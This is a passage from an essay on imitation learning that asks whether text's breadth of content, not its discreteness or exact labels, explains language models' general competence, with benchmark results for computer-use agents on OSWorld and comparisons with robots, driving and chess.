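Chess is strong evidence that discrete actions, exact labels and known dynamics don't produce broad competence by themselves. A network that copies chess games learns only about chess, however well it copies them, while a language model also learns about cooking, contract law and everything else people write about. These properties can explain why models copy text so accurately, but the breadth of what they learn has to come from the text's content.

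### Operating a computer had few records

In computer use, people and programs can take the same keyboard and mouse actions. Keypresses are discrete, the cursor moves on a grid of pixels, and people can undo many mistakes. But until recently, few records combined what was on the screen with what the user did. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes such demonstrations as extremely costly and slow to collect. Computer use is therefore a good test of what happens when researchers supply the missing data.

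OSWorld is a common test made up of 369 desktop computer tasks, of which people complete about 72%. *Watch and Learn* converted web videos into records of actions and put some of them in a model's prompt as examples, which raised success on OSWorld by up to 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the records also helped, and produced the best result among models of about 7 billion parameters on a second benchmark with a 15-step limit. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) pretrained a model on actions inferred from unlabelled videos and improved on its baselines, but its best result on OSWorld-Verified, a more stable version of the test, was only about 16%.

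Other projects got much higher scores by adding different methods. *OSGym* (2025) used existing AI agents to demonstrate tasks on 1,024 virtual computers, recording about 1,420 runs a minute. At five minutes per run, a person would need 118 hours to record what the agents produced in one minute. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the recorded runs and then with reinforcement learning, succeeded on 56.3% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks. Its size may also explain some of its lead over smaller models.

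*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports a success rate of 72.6% on the original test, slightly above the human figure. The system made several attempts at each task in parallel and used a judge to select the best one. This improvement depended on running the attempts on separate virtual computers, so that a failed attempt didn't affect the others, rather than on copying.

By 2026 developers were expanding several parts of training at once. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that generates new tasks with checkable results and trains models on them by reinforcement learning. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that performance grew with the size of the model, the number of tasks and the computing infrastructure. Its developers changed both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning tasks between versions, so we can't tell how much the demonstrations contributed to the improvement.

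Performance rose after researchers began collecting records, but the studies that isolate the effect of video records show fairly small gains. Many of these models had also already learned from text and pictures. A model that can read "Save as" on a menu needs far fewer demonstrations to learn what the menu does.

### Which advantages can money or method replace?

Any system that learns by copying what people do seems to need action labels in some form. Even the robots that started from video needed recordings that included commands. But most of the labels don't have to come from people, as the Minecraft project showed. Labels are still hard to get when the important part of an action is invisible, such as the force of a grip.

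A matching body helps a great deal, but varied robot training and software that converts movements can partly replace it.

Companies can buy more data, as they are now doing for robots, and more data improves imitation in driving and chess as well as in text. But volume isn't enough. Film is plentiful, but models learn reasoning poorly from it, and examples of rare driving situations help a model more than another week of driving on an empty motorway. Variety is harder to buy than volume because someone has to think of the missing situations.

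Discrete actions seem mainly a convenience. Robots have learned to fold laundry and walk using continuous commands. A network can also predict movements in chunks or output them as tokens, as *DAP* does for driving, though both methods have limits when a system is unstable on its own.

Low-stakes errors are less of an advantage while a model is copying than afterwards. A network can learn from recordings of surgeons without harming anyone, but it can't safely practise on patients. When mistakes do little harm, developers can let a model make thousands of attempts, reward the good ones and release it before it is fully reliable. Simulators and virtual computers provide some of the same freedom if they resemble the real task closely enough.

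The range of human thought in text may be its hardest advantage to replace. Chess has nearly all of text's practical conveniences, but imitating chess games produces only a narrow skill. A robot probably doesn't need this range to fold shirts well, but a household robot has to understand requests and know that a wet phone shouldn't go in the oven. Developers already give robots such knowledge by building them on networks that have learned from text.

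### Why the fields aren't independent

This borrowing makes the systems in the table harder to compare. π0 and many other robot models started as vision-language models, computer-use agents can often read before they see their first demonstration, and a language model rewrites the instructions for Veo. If these systems do well, text may be part of the reason. Chess networks such as BT4 are an exception because they learned the game without any text.

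Some of language models' lead over video and robot models could also come from investment. Language models have attracted enormous spending since their early success, which paid for larger networks and more reinforcement learning. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, since Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, as Patel pointed out. Levine replied that the technology for understanding a car's surroundings was poor at the time, so we can learn little from many of those years about what modern imitation learning could have done with the same money.

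A cleaner experiment would keep the practical advantages of text and change only its content. Researchers could train two identical networks, one on ordinary writing and the other on an equal amount of computer logs, which also consist of discrete symbols that a network can copy exactly. They could then give both networks the same further training and test them on new tasks. If the network trained on logs did nearly as well, the convenience of text would matter more than Levine's argument implies. If it did much worse, the difference would have to come from what people write about.
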